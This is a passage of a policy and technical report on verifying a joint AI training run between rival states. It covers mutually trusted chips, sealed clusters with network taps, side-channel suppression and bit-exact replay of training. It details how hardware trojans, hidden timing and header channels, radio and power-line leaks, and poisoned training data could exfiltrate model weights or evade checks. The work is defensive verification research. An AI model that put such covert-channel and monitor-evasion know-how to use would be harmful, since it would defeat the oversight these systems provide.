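Aarne and Petrie, writing about international uses of FlexHEG, describe three ways rivals could come to trust the design. The quickest is to have experts from both sides examine an existing security chip. But chipmakers design commercial chips to resist less determined attackers and rush them to market, and they often tie the security functions to secret parts of a larger processor.

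*Double Blind Evals* (2026) runs into this problem with the confidential computing features of AMD's and Intel's processors. Outsiders can rebuild the software above the lowest layers, but the code inside the security processor is closed, so users have to trust the vendor. The paper points out that every customer gets the same low-level code, so a cloud operator cannot use it to target one victim. That is much less reassuring when the vendor is the suspect. An American firm would know which cluster it was supplying, and a hidden function in the code could be triggered by a signal that only this cluster would receive.

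Open designs avoid some of these difficulties, but others may still miss the flaws in a published design. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the National Security Agency (NSA) deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, though the two cases turned out quite differently.

IBM developed the DES cipher in the 1970s with the NSA's involvement. Critics suspected a backdoor in its S-boxes, tables of numbers that nobody had publicly explained. Around 1990, cryptographers outside government discovered a new method of attack and found that the tables resisted it unusually well. IBM's designers had already known about the method but kept it secret. The real weakness of DES was its publicly known key length of only 56 bits. In 1998, a purpose-built machine found a key in less than three days.

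Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that became an American standard in 2006, gave better grounds for suspicion. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose its constants could have kept a secret number and used it to predict all future output from a short sample. The standard was public, but reading it could not reveal whether anyone had done so. After documents leaked by Edward Snowden strengthened the suspicion in 2013, the American standards agency withdrew the generator.

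A joint review should therefore ask for the design files and, as Aarne and Petrie want, the designers' justification for every choice. An unexplained constant would fail that test even if nobody could show it was harmful.

### Designing a new one together

The second approach is to start from scratch, with engineers from both countries agreeing on each choice as they make it. Aarne and Petrie think this may be most necessary for the enclosure. Engineers can prove mathematically that a processor's logic meets its specification, but there is no comparable proof that an enclosure will resist every drill, laser and probe.

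A joint design team also gives each government a chance to plant a flaw. In Petrie and Aarne's example, a state steers the team towards an enclosure material that a certain type of laser can penetrate. They concede that such weaknesses "may be highly difficult to confidently protect against". A state with a large secret research programme on breaking hardware would have an advantage, because it could argue sincerely for several good options while knowing that it could defeat one of them.

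### Two processors that must agree

Under the third approach, each side designs and makes its own guarantee processor to the same public specification, so the two sides don't need to agree on a chip. Every device contains both processors, which receive the same data, and the device locks if their outputs differ. Aarne and Petrie also suggest nesting two enclosures, one from each side. They guess that doubling everything might raise the extra cost from 5% to 10% of the accelerator's price.

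A backdoor in the American processor would then not be enough to get a false result approved, because the Chinese processor's output would not match. Third countries could also rely on the device, provided they did not think the two rivals were colluding.

However, something has to compare the outputs, and Aarne and Petrie don't describe that part in detail. A comparator built by an American firm could secretly pass whatever the American processor produced. Both sides would have to trust a neutral firm, and the paired design is supposed to remove the need for such trust. Using two comparators, one from each side, raises the nuclear inspectors' problem of who handles the item last, because the last comparator could change the output after the other had approved it.

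Signatures solve much of this for messages. Each processor signs the output with its own key, and the receiving device accepts it only if both signatures are valid. Altering the message after either processor signs it would invalidate that processor's signature. *Sealed Computation* (2019) identified no trusted-computing mechanism that could hold the shared credentials of mutually distrustful parties in one trusted container, but with two signatures the parties don't need to share a container. For physical control, the parties could wire two switches in series, one for each processor, so that the accelerator runs only when both are closed.

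Neither side then has to trust a shared comparator, but either can stop the run alone. A government could program its processor to disagree and then blame a fault. The excuse would be plausible because pairs would also disagree by accident. If each pair did so once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, the 20,000 devices in the example would produce 288 false alarms in 60 days, nearly five a day.

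A party might also force disagreements without wanting to end the run. After weeks of stoppages, tired engineers on both sides would be tempted to loosen the comparison or switch it off, and the supplying party could then use a trojan that the comparison would have caught. Investigators might also open a faulty device, letting a government examine its rival's processor.

The parties could reduce these incentives by having the device report a mismatch and keep running, locking only after several mismatches. They could also save the inputs. Unlike an accelerator, a guarantee processor can follow an exact public specification, so each government could run the saved inputs through its own simulation and see which processor gave the wrong answer. This would not prove intent, but the side whose processor kept failing would find the failures harder to dismiss.

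Petrie and Aarne suggest adding a third processor and letting the majority decide, which would prevent one faulty chip from stopping everything. In the example, the third processor would presumably come from the host country. If the host sided with the United States, the two countries could outvote China on matters that China's own people were supposed to check.

Matching outputs from the two processors do not protect secrets either. Both processors handle the encryption keys, so a malicious one might leak them through small variations in its timing or power use while always giving the right answer. The two would also need identical random numbers to produce identical output. If one side generated those numbers alone, it could predict the keys, so the parties would have to combine secret numbers from both sides, as with the starting seed for the training.

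### Who can change the rules

The guarantee processor's own software will need fixes, and whoever can update it can change what it checks. Petrie and Aarne propose that it accept an update only if a set number of the authorised parties have signed it. With two parties, both would have to sign, so either could block an urgent fix as well as a malicious change.

The device could require a fresh licence periodically to make sure that owners install updates, and Petrie and colleagues suggest every three months. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) goes further and proposes building many licence-checking blocks into the accelerator, so that removing a few would not let the chip run without a licence. That might work well against smugglers, but in a joint run the accelerator's designer would add the blocks, and the relying party could not independently verify who else could operate them.

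The example run lasts only 60 days, so the parties could issue one three-month licence at the start and avoid renewals. Neither party could then stop the cluster by withholding a signature.

### Watching the factory

A trusted design is of little use if the factory makes something else. Aarne and Petrie propose that an international body, the member states or both oversee production. Where possible, the manufacturing machines would be locked to the agreed design, and making anything else would require the overseers' permission. A different organisation would test the finished processors, which would be assigned to laboratories at random. Each bloc would keep representatives on site, alongside cameras, and the chips would travel in tamper-evident packaging.

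The overseers would also take a random sample for imaging and distribute the rest at random among customers, so that a saboteur could not steer a bad batch towards its target. Aarne and Petrie propose publishing the whole procedure and paying intelligence agencies to try to defeat it. They reason that the most likely attackers are the participating states, which will know the procedure anyway, so secrecy would mainly keep out independent critics.

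To get a bad chip through, an attacker would have to corrupt the manufacturing, the random allocation and a testing laboratory, and the chip would then have to be left out of the sample. That would be difficult, but each step depends on people a government might recruit. Aarne and Petrie also propose background checks for links to intelligence agencies, but these seem a weak defence when the government supplying the records may also have placed the agent.

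Most of this apparatus is meant for a worldwide system, and a single joint run would need far less of it. If each guarantee processor measured 100 square millimetres, all 20,000 would fit on just over 30 standard silicon wafers, not counting spares and defects. Inspectors from both sides could follow every wafer through the factory. They could not do that for the accelerators, which the supplying party may have made long before the agreement.

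### How much of it exists

Petrie and colleagues recommend building on OpenTitan or Caliptra, two open designs for a root of trust. OpenTitan, which Google and several partners launched in 2019, is a complete small security chip. In February 2025 Google announced that the Taiwanese firm Nuvoton was making the first production version. Caliptra is a block that goes inside a larger processor. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia introduced it in 2022 and released version 1.0 in 2024. American firms lead both projects, but Chinese engineers can read the published logic and build their own version.

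Both check firmware and protect keys, but neither is a guarantee processor, because they don't recompute training steps or handle hundreds of gigabytes per second. A manufacturer also adds its own physical layout and analogue circuits, which it usually keeps confidential. Petrie and Aarne estimate that designing an open guarantee processor would take 10 to 40 person-years, and their estimates for the whole programme add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years.

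FlexHEG was at an early stage. The prototype that Petrie and Aarne described in 2025 measured an accelerator's power use from outside, which is much simpler than placing a device in the path of its data. They hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027. They estimated that this would take two to four years if the devices could easily be added to existing hardware, and about four to eight years if accelerator designers had to build them in and wait for older chips to drop out of use. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, call for a publicly backed research programme to speed this up.

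Processors from the Chinese company Hygon show that one country's security functions can run on another country's chip design. AMD licensed its Zen processor design to joint ventures with a Chinese partner in 2016, and Hygon began selling server processors based on it in 2018. The processors support the Chinese encryption standards SM2, SM3 and SM4, and Hygon's version of confidential computing uses certificates that lead back to Hygon instead of AMD. In 2019 the United States put Hygon on its trade blacklist, and AMD stopped providing new technology.

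An accelerator made this way would address one of China's complaints about Nvidia's confidential computing, that every attestation report depends on an American key. But Hygon's changes to the key and the encryption did not rule out a hidden function in the AMD-designed cores. Hygon also replaced one country's root of trust with another's, whereas a shared cluster would need both at once.

### Could rivals share a trusted data centre?

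If such devices worked, they might support a mutually trusted data centre, whose results both governments would accept. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a version proposed by Yonadav Shavit, in which a neutral cluster would run the checks on a state's declared training. Harack and colleagues think two states could probably verify compliance with rules for AI data centres within a few years if they tried seriously, and one of their schemes includes a small "mutually verified" centre.

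Scher and Thiergart find it unclear what it would take for both sides to trust a security processor. They still list it among the projects that need an early start, and they estimate that FlexHEG needs two to five years of research. They think generous access for inspectors can often make up for immature technology. That counts in favour of a joint training run, where both sides would have such access from the beginning.

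Cankaya, who would avoid mutually trusted chips altogether, argues that a system for a sudden agreement would have to be ready in weeks or months. Cankaya also doubts that enclosures will give full assurance against a highly capable state in the near future, if ever. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) adds that an update could not repair a trojan in the silicon once the chip was in use. The paper accepts that open designs and supply chains could add a layer of protection.

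Aarne and Petrie are more hopeful. They expect that an early version could follow fairly quickly and that "a very high degree of assurance could likely be achieved given sufficient time". In *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) also call the idea ambitious but technically feasible.

Much of this disagreement is about how much time there is to prepare. For an agreement that begins next year, Cankaya has the better case, since the FlexHEG paper itself expects the first systems to fall short of full international trust. With a decade to prepare, two governments might well come to trust a small processor that they had designed together and monitored throughout manufacturing. That trust seems much less likely to extend to the far larger accelerator beside it, whose design belongs to one side.

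The field seems to be moving towards designs that do not depend on shared trust. According to *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, about 40 researchers and company representatives met in 2026 to plan verification systems. They included Petrie and staff from TamperSec, a firm developing enclosures for accelerators. Cankaya reports that they mostly agreed on a first version, which would add separate devices to existing data centres and work "without trusting either side's chips". That need not mean abandoning FlexHEG, which Baker and colleagues class as a kind of network tap. A guarantee processor on the network card would monitor much of the same traffic as a tap on the cable, but the two sides could inspect the cable far more easily.

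## Sealing the cluster and monitoring its cables

An accelerator with a hidden trojan can do less harm if it cannot communicate with anyone outside. Several designs from 2026 therefore treat every accelerator as untrusted, seal the building, and control the few cables that pass through its walls. *If you can't trust then verify*, a plain-language account of Cankaya's version, calls it a "Glass Perimeter" because only light in glass fibres connects the two sides' electronics.

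Cankaya and colleagues describe the most detailed design, the Secure Gateway Device. It sits on the cables between the cluster and the outside world, records what crosses, and removes places where a message could be hidden. They designed it for a state that runs its own data centre for customers while a rival monitors it. But in the example run, both governments would be monitoring, and one of them might secretly control the chips.

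### One packet through the gateway

If the cluster sends status reports to Washington and Beijing, a compromised server could hide secrets in how it sends them. Networks divide data into packets, each with contents and a header. The header holds addresses and several numbers that the sender can choose freely, such as the port number, which distinguishes one connection from another. A computer opening a connection typically picks one of about 28,000 ports, so the server could hide nearly 15 bits in that choice. It could leak a 32-byte encryption key over eighteen connections.

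The gateway deals with such a packet as follows:

1. Before the packet arrives, a device from each side helps to generate a queue of random numbers, using the same exchange of hashes as for the training seed.
2. The gateway overwrites the port number and other free fields with the next numbers in the queue and sets unused padding to zero. It remembers the original port so that it can deliver any reply.
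3. It holds the packet briefly and releases it on a fixed schedule, so that the gaps between packets carry no message.
4. A separate processor hashes the contents and sends only the hash to the monitoring party, over its own fibre.
5. Glass splitters on the fibres give both sides a copy of the light. Each side can check that the gateway used the right random numbers, and the monitored party can recompute the hash to confirm that nothing else went out with it.

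The numbers have to be random because an attacker who can predict some of them can hijack the connection. They have to come from both sides because a party that chose them by itself could encode a message in them.

If an American-made gateway let an accelerator's chosen port number through, the Chinese copy would show a number that did not match the queue. The Chinese side would notice only as the packet left, but stealing a key would take 18 such packets. Neither government has to trust the gateway if it trusts its own checking device. In a joint run, each could also attach its own hash processor and keep its own log.

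The number and order of packets can also carry a message. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that on a fast link, the number of packets released every 10 milliseconds could encode 19 bits, or 1,900 bits per second, and the order could encode far more. To prevent this, they propose that the gateway send a fixed number of packets from each connection in a fixed order.

### Splitters, one-way links and re-sent signals

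The simplest splitter is two glass fibres fused together so that some light crosses from one to the other. It has no transistors, memory or power supply, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope. Cankaya suggests making these parts easy to swap, so that inspectors can remove one without warning and take it to a laboratory.

A one-way link lets a party send instructions into a sealed room without getting anything back. The sending end has a laser but no light sensor, and the receiving end has a sensor but no laser. An optical isolator between them blocks light travelling back towards the sender. Splitters on both sides of the isolator would reveal any returning light that got through.

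A malicious transmitter could hide a second message in a correct one by slightly varying the light's colour, polarisation or timing. To remove these variations, the other party converts the light into electrical bits and sends the bits on with its own laser. Another splitter returns a copy of the new signal to the original sender, who can compare it with the original to check that the other party has not altered the message.

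This arrangement still needs electronics. Cankaya points out that a fast optical receiver contains a sophisticated signal processor, which is hard to secure. The glass parts are useful because each side can connect a receiver it trusts without trusting the other side's.

### Unexplained information in the outputs

A gateway can clean a packet's header, but it cannot rewrite the contents without changing the message, so a data centre that answers customers' questions could leak a lot of data through its answers. The monitoring party can rerun a question and compare the answers, but it has to tolerate small differences caused by rounding. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cheat could hide about 0.1 bits in each token within that tolerance. If 200,000 accelerators each produced 2,000 tokens per second, the leak would reach 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model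 in under three days.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a proposal at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, sets out to limit this quantity directly. All traffic passes through a device controlled by the monitoring party, which records commitments to it. That party later picks outputs at random, and the operator has to show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs would have predicted them well. In information theory, an output to which the permitted computation gives probability *p* contains

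−log₂ *p*

bits that the computation does not explain. An output that was certain contains none, and one that had an even chance contains one bit. Better predictions therefore leave less room for a hidden message. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that software can reproduce a GPU's rounding exactly, which could bring the unexplained part close to zero.

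A joint training run should be easier to seal than a commercial service because it has no customers. The parties could load all the data beforehand, keep the checkpoints inside, and let out only fingerprints and short status reports. They could also cap the speed of the outgoing link. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, reports that Anthropic already limits outgoing bandwidth to protect its models' weights. A cap of 100 kilobits per second would let at most 65 gigabytes leave the example cluster in 60 days, about 3% of the model's size.

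A cap does not protect short secrets, however. A checkpoint's fingerprint looks random and is the same length as a common encryption key, so a compromised server could send a key in its place. Each party should therefore calculate the fingerprints with its own hash processor.

Failure reports could also leak information. If the cluster reported each interruption to the nearest second, a chip rigged to time its failures could encode almost 12 bits in the second of the hour at which each one occurred. The roughly 570 reports expected in the example run could carry up to 26 keys. Reporting only a daily total would remove most of that capacity.

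### What a hidden circuit could still do

In a well-sealed cluster, a hidden circuit that copied the weights could not send them out. It would also be hard to send such a circuit a command to switch off the chips. Cankaya and colleagues do not limit hidden messages going into a data centre, because customers can type anything they like. But the parties to a joint run could close the incoming link after loading the data, so a government that wanted to stop the chips during a later crisis could not send the command by cable.

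A timer could still stop the chips, but it would be set before delivery. The supplying party could not adjust it to an unforeseen crisis, so it would provide much less leverage. Alternatively, a circuit could be designed to stop the chips unless it regularly received a signal from outside. The parties might expose such a circuit by sealing the cluster for a rehearsal that lasted longer than the longest gap the circuit allowed between signals.

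The training data can also carry a command, as the malicious extension in *(A)iSpy* showed. A technician replacing a card could bring in a message on the new card or take data out on the old one. Inspectors from both sides would have to watch every repair, and the old cards should stay in the building.

The perimeter does not stop a circuit from corrupting the arithmetic, so the parties would still have to recompute some of the work on other hardware.

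### Why training is harder to monitor

When a cluster answers questions, a few hundred accelerators can hold a whole model and work as a separate unit, so only the questions, the answers and some administrative data need to cross the unit's boundary. In training, all 20,000 accelerators must combine their gradients at every step, so the parties must either seal the whole cluster as one unit, with no view of what happens inside, or put network taps on its fastest cables. *If you can't trust then verify* adds that training produces long stretches of calculation between checkpoints, rather than pairs of questions and answers to check.

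Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates the traffic for a unit of 256 Nvidia accelerators and the cost of the taps:

| Location of the taps | Traffic per 256 accelerators | What they record | Cost as a share of the data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of the building | under 1 gigabit per second | everything | under 0.01% |
| Cables to storage | about 3,000 gigabits per second to allow for | hashes of everything | 0.3–0.5% |
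| Cables between accelerators | up to about 205,000 gigabits per second | a random sample | 0.2–1.5% |

The first figure assumes that the accelerators are running inference at full speed. Cankaya had no data on the other traffic that crosses the edge of a real AI data centre. But even with 100 times as much traffic, the parts to monitor a site with 200,000 accelerators would cost about $885,000, compared with $9.3 billion for the site. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that hard drives to store everything that 100,000 accelerators send out in a year would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre.

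Recording all the traffic inside a training cluster is infeasible. At full capacity, the cables between the accelerators in the example could carry about 2,000 terabytes per second, or a thousand copies of the model's weights. Cankaya would therefore put a splitter on every cable and use an optical switch to connect one randomly chosen cable at a time to a recorder, so that the accelerators could not predict which cable was being recorded.

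A recorder that captured 0.01% of the traffic would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of catching a single altered transfer. If a trojan altered about 30,000 transfers, the recorder would have a 95% chance of catching at least one. Sampling therefore works much better against interference that continues throughout the run than against a few well-chosen changes.

The splitters can also cause failures, because each diverts 5–10% of the light and fast links can tolerate little loss. Cankaya expects that even a 10% split would measurably increase failures. Splitters generally don't work on the cheaper type of fibre used for some short connections. Replacing that fibre and its transmitters in an existing cluster would add about 1% to the total cost.

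Copper cables are a bigger obstacle. Accelerators in the same server or rack often exchange data over them, and copying an electrical signal at these speeds takes active electronics. One option is to modify the switch chips, which requires their manufacturer's help. For NVLink, the manufacturer is Nvidia, the company China suspects. The other option is to add repeater chips that output a copy, but each repeater would delay the signal significantly, and its manufacturer would have to help. Cankaya expects either option to take at least a year before production could begin.

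Nvidia's confidential computing would also hinder this monitoring. It can encrypt traffic with keys that even the data centre's operator never sees, so the taps would record data that nobody could later check. The two governments might have to switch it off on the links they wanted to monitor.

### Radio, power lines and sound

Monitoring the cables does not help if data can leave by another route. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) surveys these other routes. In one experiment, ordinary memory chips sent 100,000 bits per second by radio through a 15-centimetre concrete wall. In another, software sent 1,000 bits per second through a power line by varying how hard a processor worked.

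Hidden equipment could send data far faster. Purpose-built ultrasonic transmitters have sent 800,000 bits per second through 70 centimetres of air and about 17 million through six centimetres of steel. The pipes and water that cool the accelerators can also carry sound and electrical signals.

The survey aims to limit such leaks to a few thousand bits per second, because removing them completely would be much more expensive. It relies on the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which gives the most information that a noisy channel can carry:

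*C* = *B* × log₂(1 + *S*/*N*).

*C* is the limit in bits per second, *B* is the width of the frequency band in hertz, and *S*/*N* is the strength of the signal divided by that of the noise. A defender can weaken the signal, add noise, or both. Limiting a one-gigahertz band to 1,000 bits per second requires noise about 1.4 million times stronger than the signal.

In MIRI's example, a metal enclosure surrounds each group of eight racks, with a radio jammer inside. A sensor checks for hidden transmissions, either during brief pauses in the jamming or by subtracting the jamming noise, which the defender knows. Vibration-absorbing mounts and air gaps block sound, and the cooling water falls through air into a transparent tank, so the water doesn't form a continuous path. A sheet of tempered glass under each rack shatters if someone drills up from a tunnel.

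Power cables need filters, but commercial filters let low frequencies through. MIRI calculates that the cables of one eight-rack group could still carry up to 4.3 million bits per second. At that rate, the example model's two terabytes could be sent out in about 43 days, well within the length of the training run. Injecting noise would cut the rate to tens of bits per second per cable.

The survey estimates that the parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 per group, or 0.1–0.5% of the cost of the racks. If the example cluster consisted of such racks, it would need 35 groups, with parts costing about $1.2–5.3 million in total. Guards and inspections would cost extra. Taking apart a sample of ten racks could destroy tens of millions of dollars' worth of equipment.

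At 5,000 bits per second, stealing the example model would take about a century, or almost three years if all 35 groups leaked at that rate. But a 32-byte key would take only a twentieth of a second, and a command to switch off could be even shorter. The parties should therefore keep even encrypted checkpoints inside the building until the end of the run, so that a thief who got a key out would have nothing to decrypt with it.

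MIRI's design has one defender, who generates the noise, and one suspect, who cannot predict it. In a joint run, either government might be the thief, and each could subtract its own noise, so each would need its own jammer with its own secret noise. Each would also want to inspect the other's jammer, since a powerful radio transmitter beside the accelerators would be a good place to hide a relay.

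### Checking what is in the memory

A memory challenge tests whether a machine holds the data it should. A checking device requests the contents of randomly chosen memory locations and measures how quickly the answers arrive. A server can read its own memory in about a tenth of a microsecond. Fetching the data from another server adds one or two microseconds, and reading it from a fast solid-state drive takes at least three.

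The same method can show that a machine has no room in memory for anything else. The checker fills the entire memory with random data, which cannot be compressed, and then requests randomly chosen pieces of it. If 1% of the memory is secretly used for something else, 300 requests have a 95% chance of exposing it.

The parties could use this test before the run to clear out old programs and data, and again afterwards. Using it afterwards may matter more, because the accelerators would otherwise go back to their owner with parts of the model still in memory. But a machine can pass the test even if it contains extra memory that its maker never declared, and a very small circuit could hold a 32-byte key.

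Cankaya estimates that filling the fast memory of a whole group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their solid-state drives would take hours. But an early test by Amodo appears to have taken about a day for one rack and left more than 100 terabytes unwiped, though removing the drives beforehand would avoid much of the problem. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a checker on the network can tell one server's memory from another's by timing alone.

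### From paper to hardware

The individual parts are the most mature. Optical splitters are ordinary commercial products, and Frankfurt's stock exchange uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic. Researchers at Rice University reprogrammed a network switch to overwrite headers and disrupt hidden timing signals. Cankaya considers this switch the most advanced device of its kind, but its design relies on everyone trusting whoever runs it.

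Nobody has built the complete Secure Gateway Device. Cankaya and colleagues wrote a software simulation that handled about 39 megabits per second, and they expect a small team could build a hardware demonstration in a few months. The ICML proposal includes only a plan for a prototype. MIRI's side-channel defences come from three weeks of research. Companies already sell many of the components, but no one has tested the combination against a determined attacker.

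Some practical problems also remain open. Cankaya asks how the two sides could securely raise an alarm when their processors disagree, and how to power the taps without creating another route for leaks.

The simulation's speed, at least, should not limit a joint training run. The simulation is far too slow for a large commercial data centre, but it already handles 390 times as much traffic as a link capped at 100 kilobits per second can carry.

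## Recomputing parts of the run on the other side's chips

To catch a hidden circuit that corrupts the sealed cluster's arithmetic, the relying party can replay part of the run. It loads a saved checkpoint, repeats the training on machines it trusts, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. If the two match exactly, the agreed code and data produced that part of the run, regardless of who made the original chips.

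### What the two sides commit to

In the example run, replay could work like this:

1. Before the run, both governments approve the code and the training data, including the order of the data. They exchange hashes of all of it and generate the random seed together.
2. Every hour the cluster saves a checkpoint, and each side's own hash processor records the fingerprint.
3. The two sides then combine secret random numbers to decide whether to replay the hour that has just ended.
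4. If they do, Chinese machines load the checkpoint from the start of that hour, run the agreed code on the agreed data, and hash the result.
5. If the new fingerprint matches the recorded one, the cluster did the agreed work in that hour.

The draw has to come after the fingerprint. Otherwise a supplying party that knew which hours China would check could tamper with the others.

A replay needs the running averages that training keeps for each weight, as well as the weights themselves. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, trained a small language model designed so that outsiders could recheck every step. As in most language model training, they kept two running averages per weight, which took up eight bytes on top of the weight's own two. At ten bytes per weight, a full checkpoint of the example model would be 10 terabytes instead of two. All 1,440 checkpoints would fill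 14.4 petabytes, which would cost little compared with 20,000 accelerators.

Each replay checks only the hour it recomputes. If a saboteur alters the computation in hour 500, hour 501 starts from the altered checkpoint, so an honest replay of hour 501 will match the original run exactly, and only a replay of hour 500 can reveal the change.

Replay also cannot detect a malicious document in the agreed data, because the document would have the same effect on both sets of machines. In the *(A)iSpy* attack, for example, a replay would expose the enlarged gradients but not the marked image that triggered them.

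### Why two honest chips disagree

Two different chips usually give slightly different answers to the same problem, even when neither is faulty. Suppose a chip can keep only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it gets 100.4, rounds that to 100, adds 0.4 again and ends with 100. A second chip adds the two small numbers first, gets 0.8, and rounds 100.8 to 101.

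*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives an example in which the order of addition changes the result. Adding 10.02, about 13.1628 and 0.2 as 32-bit numbers and rounding the sum to 16 bits gives 23.390625 in one order and 23.375 in another.

An accelerator adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on how the software divides the work among its processing units. Other differences are built into the silicon, and software settings cannot remove them. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) reports that matrix units from different manufacturers, and from different generations by one manufacturer, differ in how many digits they keep while adding and in how they round.

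Small differences can also grow. In *Testing GPU Numerics* (2024), an Nvidia and an AMD chip gave slightly different results for one function, and the gap grew with each pass through a loop until the final answers differed by about 8%. Training is a very long loop, and when Srivastava's team trained the same model on three types of Nvidia GPU, the weights drifted further apart as training went on. A comparison of hashes would have failed every time, even though nobody had cheated.

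The parties could instead accept approximate matches, which works fairly well for inference. In *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), both sides used the same random numbers to choose each token, and more than 98% of the tokens then matched. The test could detect within 300 tokens that a provider had secretly compressed a model to 4-bit numbers. For training, however, any tolerance leaves room for a saboteur, and Srivastava and colleagues note that researchers have already forged training records that would pass an approximate check.

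### Getting the same bits

Srivastava's team got exact matches across the three GPU types. They calculated with 64-bit numbers and rounded each layer's output to 32 bits, which usually removed the differences. Occasionally two chips' results fell on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, so the trainer recorded which way it had rounded, and the auditor copied that choice when its own result was close to a boundary. For GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, these records took about 20 megabytes per step, and the auditor needed only about 20 entries. The method suits the example run poorly because modern accelerators get their speed from calculating with numbers of 16 bits or fewer.

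In *Verde*, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) present RepOps, a software library that makes every chip add numbers in the same order. A chip can still calculate different entries of a matrix in parallel, but it does the additions within each entry in a fixed sequence. They measured the overhead on single Nvidia GPUs using 32-bit numbers.

Cankaya's *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* leaves the original software unchanged and reproduces its rounding afterwards, using an emulator that runs on ordinary server processors. The emulator imitates four Nvidia accelerators and includes a 4-gigabyte table of the results that one of their circuits gives for exponentials. With a model of 4 billion weights, it matched the accelerators bit for bit in almost every test, except for short inputs on the H100, where Nvidia's library sometimes chose an undocumented routine.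 The data centre's operator has to record the accelerator model, the weights, the software versions, how the work was divided, and how many requests the accelerator processed together.

That result covers only inference. Training also calculates gradients, and some common software for this lets parallel units add to a shared total in whatever order they finish, so the same chip can give a different answer when it repeats the calculation. Other software fixes the order, and the paper says frontier developers already prefer it, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek.

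Two projects from late 2026 cover chips other than Nvidia's. Donaghy's team trained their model on 48 Nvidia H100s for four weeks, using a later version of RepOps. They published software for replaying any step on an Nvidia GPU, an Apple chip or an ordinary x86 or ARM processor, but they report no results from audits on non-Nvidia machines. Much of the model's arithmetic uses 8-bit integers, whose sums need no rounding, so the order of addition doesn't change the result. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) uses the same property to get identical inference results from a CPU and a GPU.

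*CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports training states identical to the last bit on AMD's MI350X and Nvidia's GB200 over 200 training steps of an 8-billion-weight model. The training used a 4-bit number format called MXFP4. The hardware can usually add such short numbers without rounding. The software accepts a matrix unit's fast result only if it is certain that no rounding happened, and otherwise calculates the result exactly by a slower method. This gets around the differences between matrix units.

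| Work | Largest model | What it covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | 117 million weights | Fine-tuning on three types of Nvidia GPU | 20–40% more time for the trainer, 30–70% for the auditor |
| Arun and colleagues | 8 billion weights | Training (1 billion) and fine-tuning (8 billion) on Nvidia GPUs | 67% more time for training and 126% for fine-tuning, on A100s |
| *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* | 4 billion weights | Inference on four types of Nvidia GPU, emulated on CPUs | Almost none for the operator, at least tenfold for the checker |
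| Donaghy and colleagues | 1.6 billion weights | A full training run on Nvidia GPUs | 5.2–6.8 times as long |
| Rhyner and colleagues | 8 billion weights | 200 training steps on Nvidia and AMD | 12–61% more time, for larger inputs |

The 60-day example run would take between 67 and 96 days with the overhead that Rhyner's team measured, and more than 300 days with the overhead of *OPEN-1B*. Nobody has tried either method on close to 20,000 accelerators, and fixing the order of addition may add more overhead as a cluster grows. In *OPEN-1B*, combining gradients across six servers took 3.5 times as long as with Nvidia's standard software.

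AMD and Apple are also American, so a match with their chips would not reassure China much. None of these projects reports a replay on Huawei's Ascend accelerators. Huawei has said that its Ascend 950 supports MXFP4, so Rhyner's method is a natural one to try there. The *OPEN-1B* software might run on Chinese server processors, since Huawei makes ARM processors and Hygon makes x86 ones. But RepOps is proprietary, and China would want its source code first.

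### An accelerator that does not know the answer

Replaying on identical chips would be much easier. Rhyner and colleagues put the overhead of getting repeatable results from the same setup at only 2% with Megatron Core, Nvidia's training software. China could then use Nvidia accelerators for the replay without trusting them completely.

Cankaya suggests pairing a small trusted device, the "instructor", with a fast untrusted accelerator, the "executor". The instructor has the result that the original cluster claimed, but it sends the executor only the inputs and then compares the executor's answer with the claim. Because the executor doesn't receive the claimed result, it can't return a matching answer without doing the calculation, even if it is compromised. The instructor only forwards files, checks signatures and compares results, so it can be simple enough for one party to build and trust.

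In a training replay, the correct result for one hour is also the starting checkpoint for the next. If the parties drew hours 500 and 501, the executor should not receive the starting checkpoint for hour 501 until it has handed in its result for hour 500. The parties would also have to clear the executor's memory between jobs and seal it off from the main cluster.

This arrangement prevents copying, but it cannot reveal a flaw that both machines share. If someone had altered only the 20,000 accelerators delivered to the site, a replay on other Nvidia chips would expose the difference. But a trojan in Nvidia's own design would be in both sets of chips. Because the replay uses the same data, it would trigger the trojan again and produce the same wrong answer. The hashes would match, and both sides would conclude that nothing had happened. A backdoor in shared firmware or a shared compiler could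 escape detection in the same way.

### Three machines from three suppliers

Cankaya recommends at least three checking clusters with different hardware, software and supply chains. Each party should have one it trusts, and so should a third party. Each cluster has its own sealed area. Optical splitters give all the clusters the same inputs, and no result leaves until their outputs agree.

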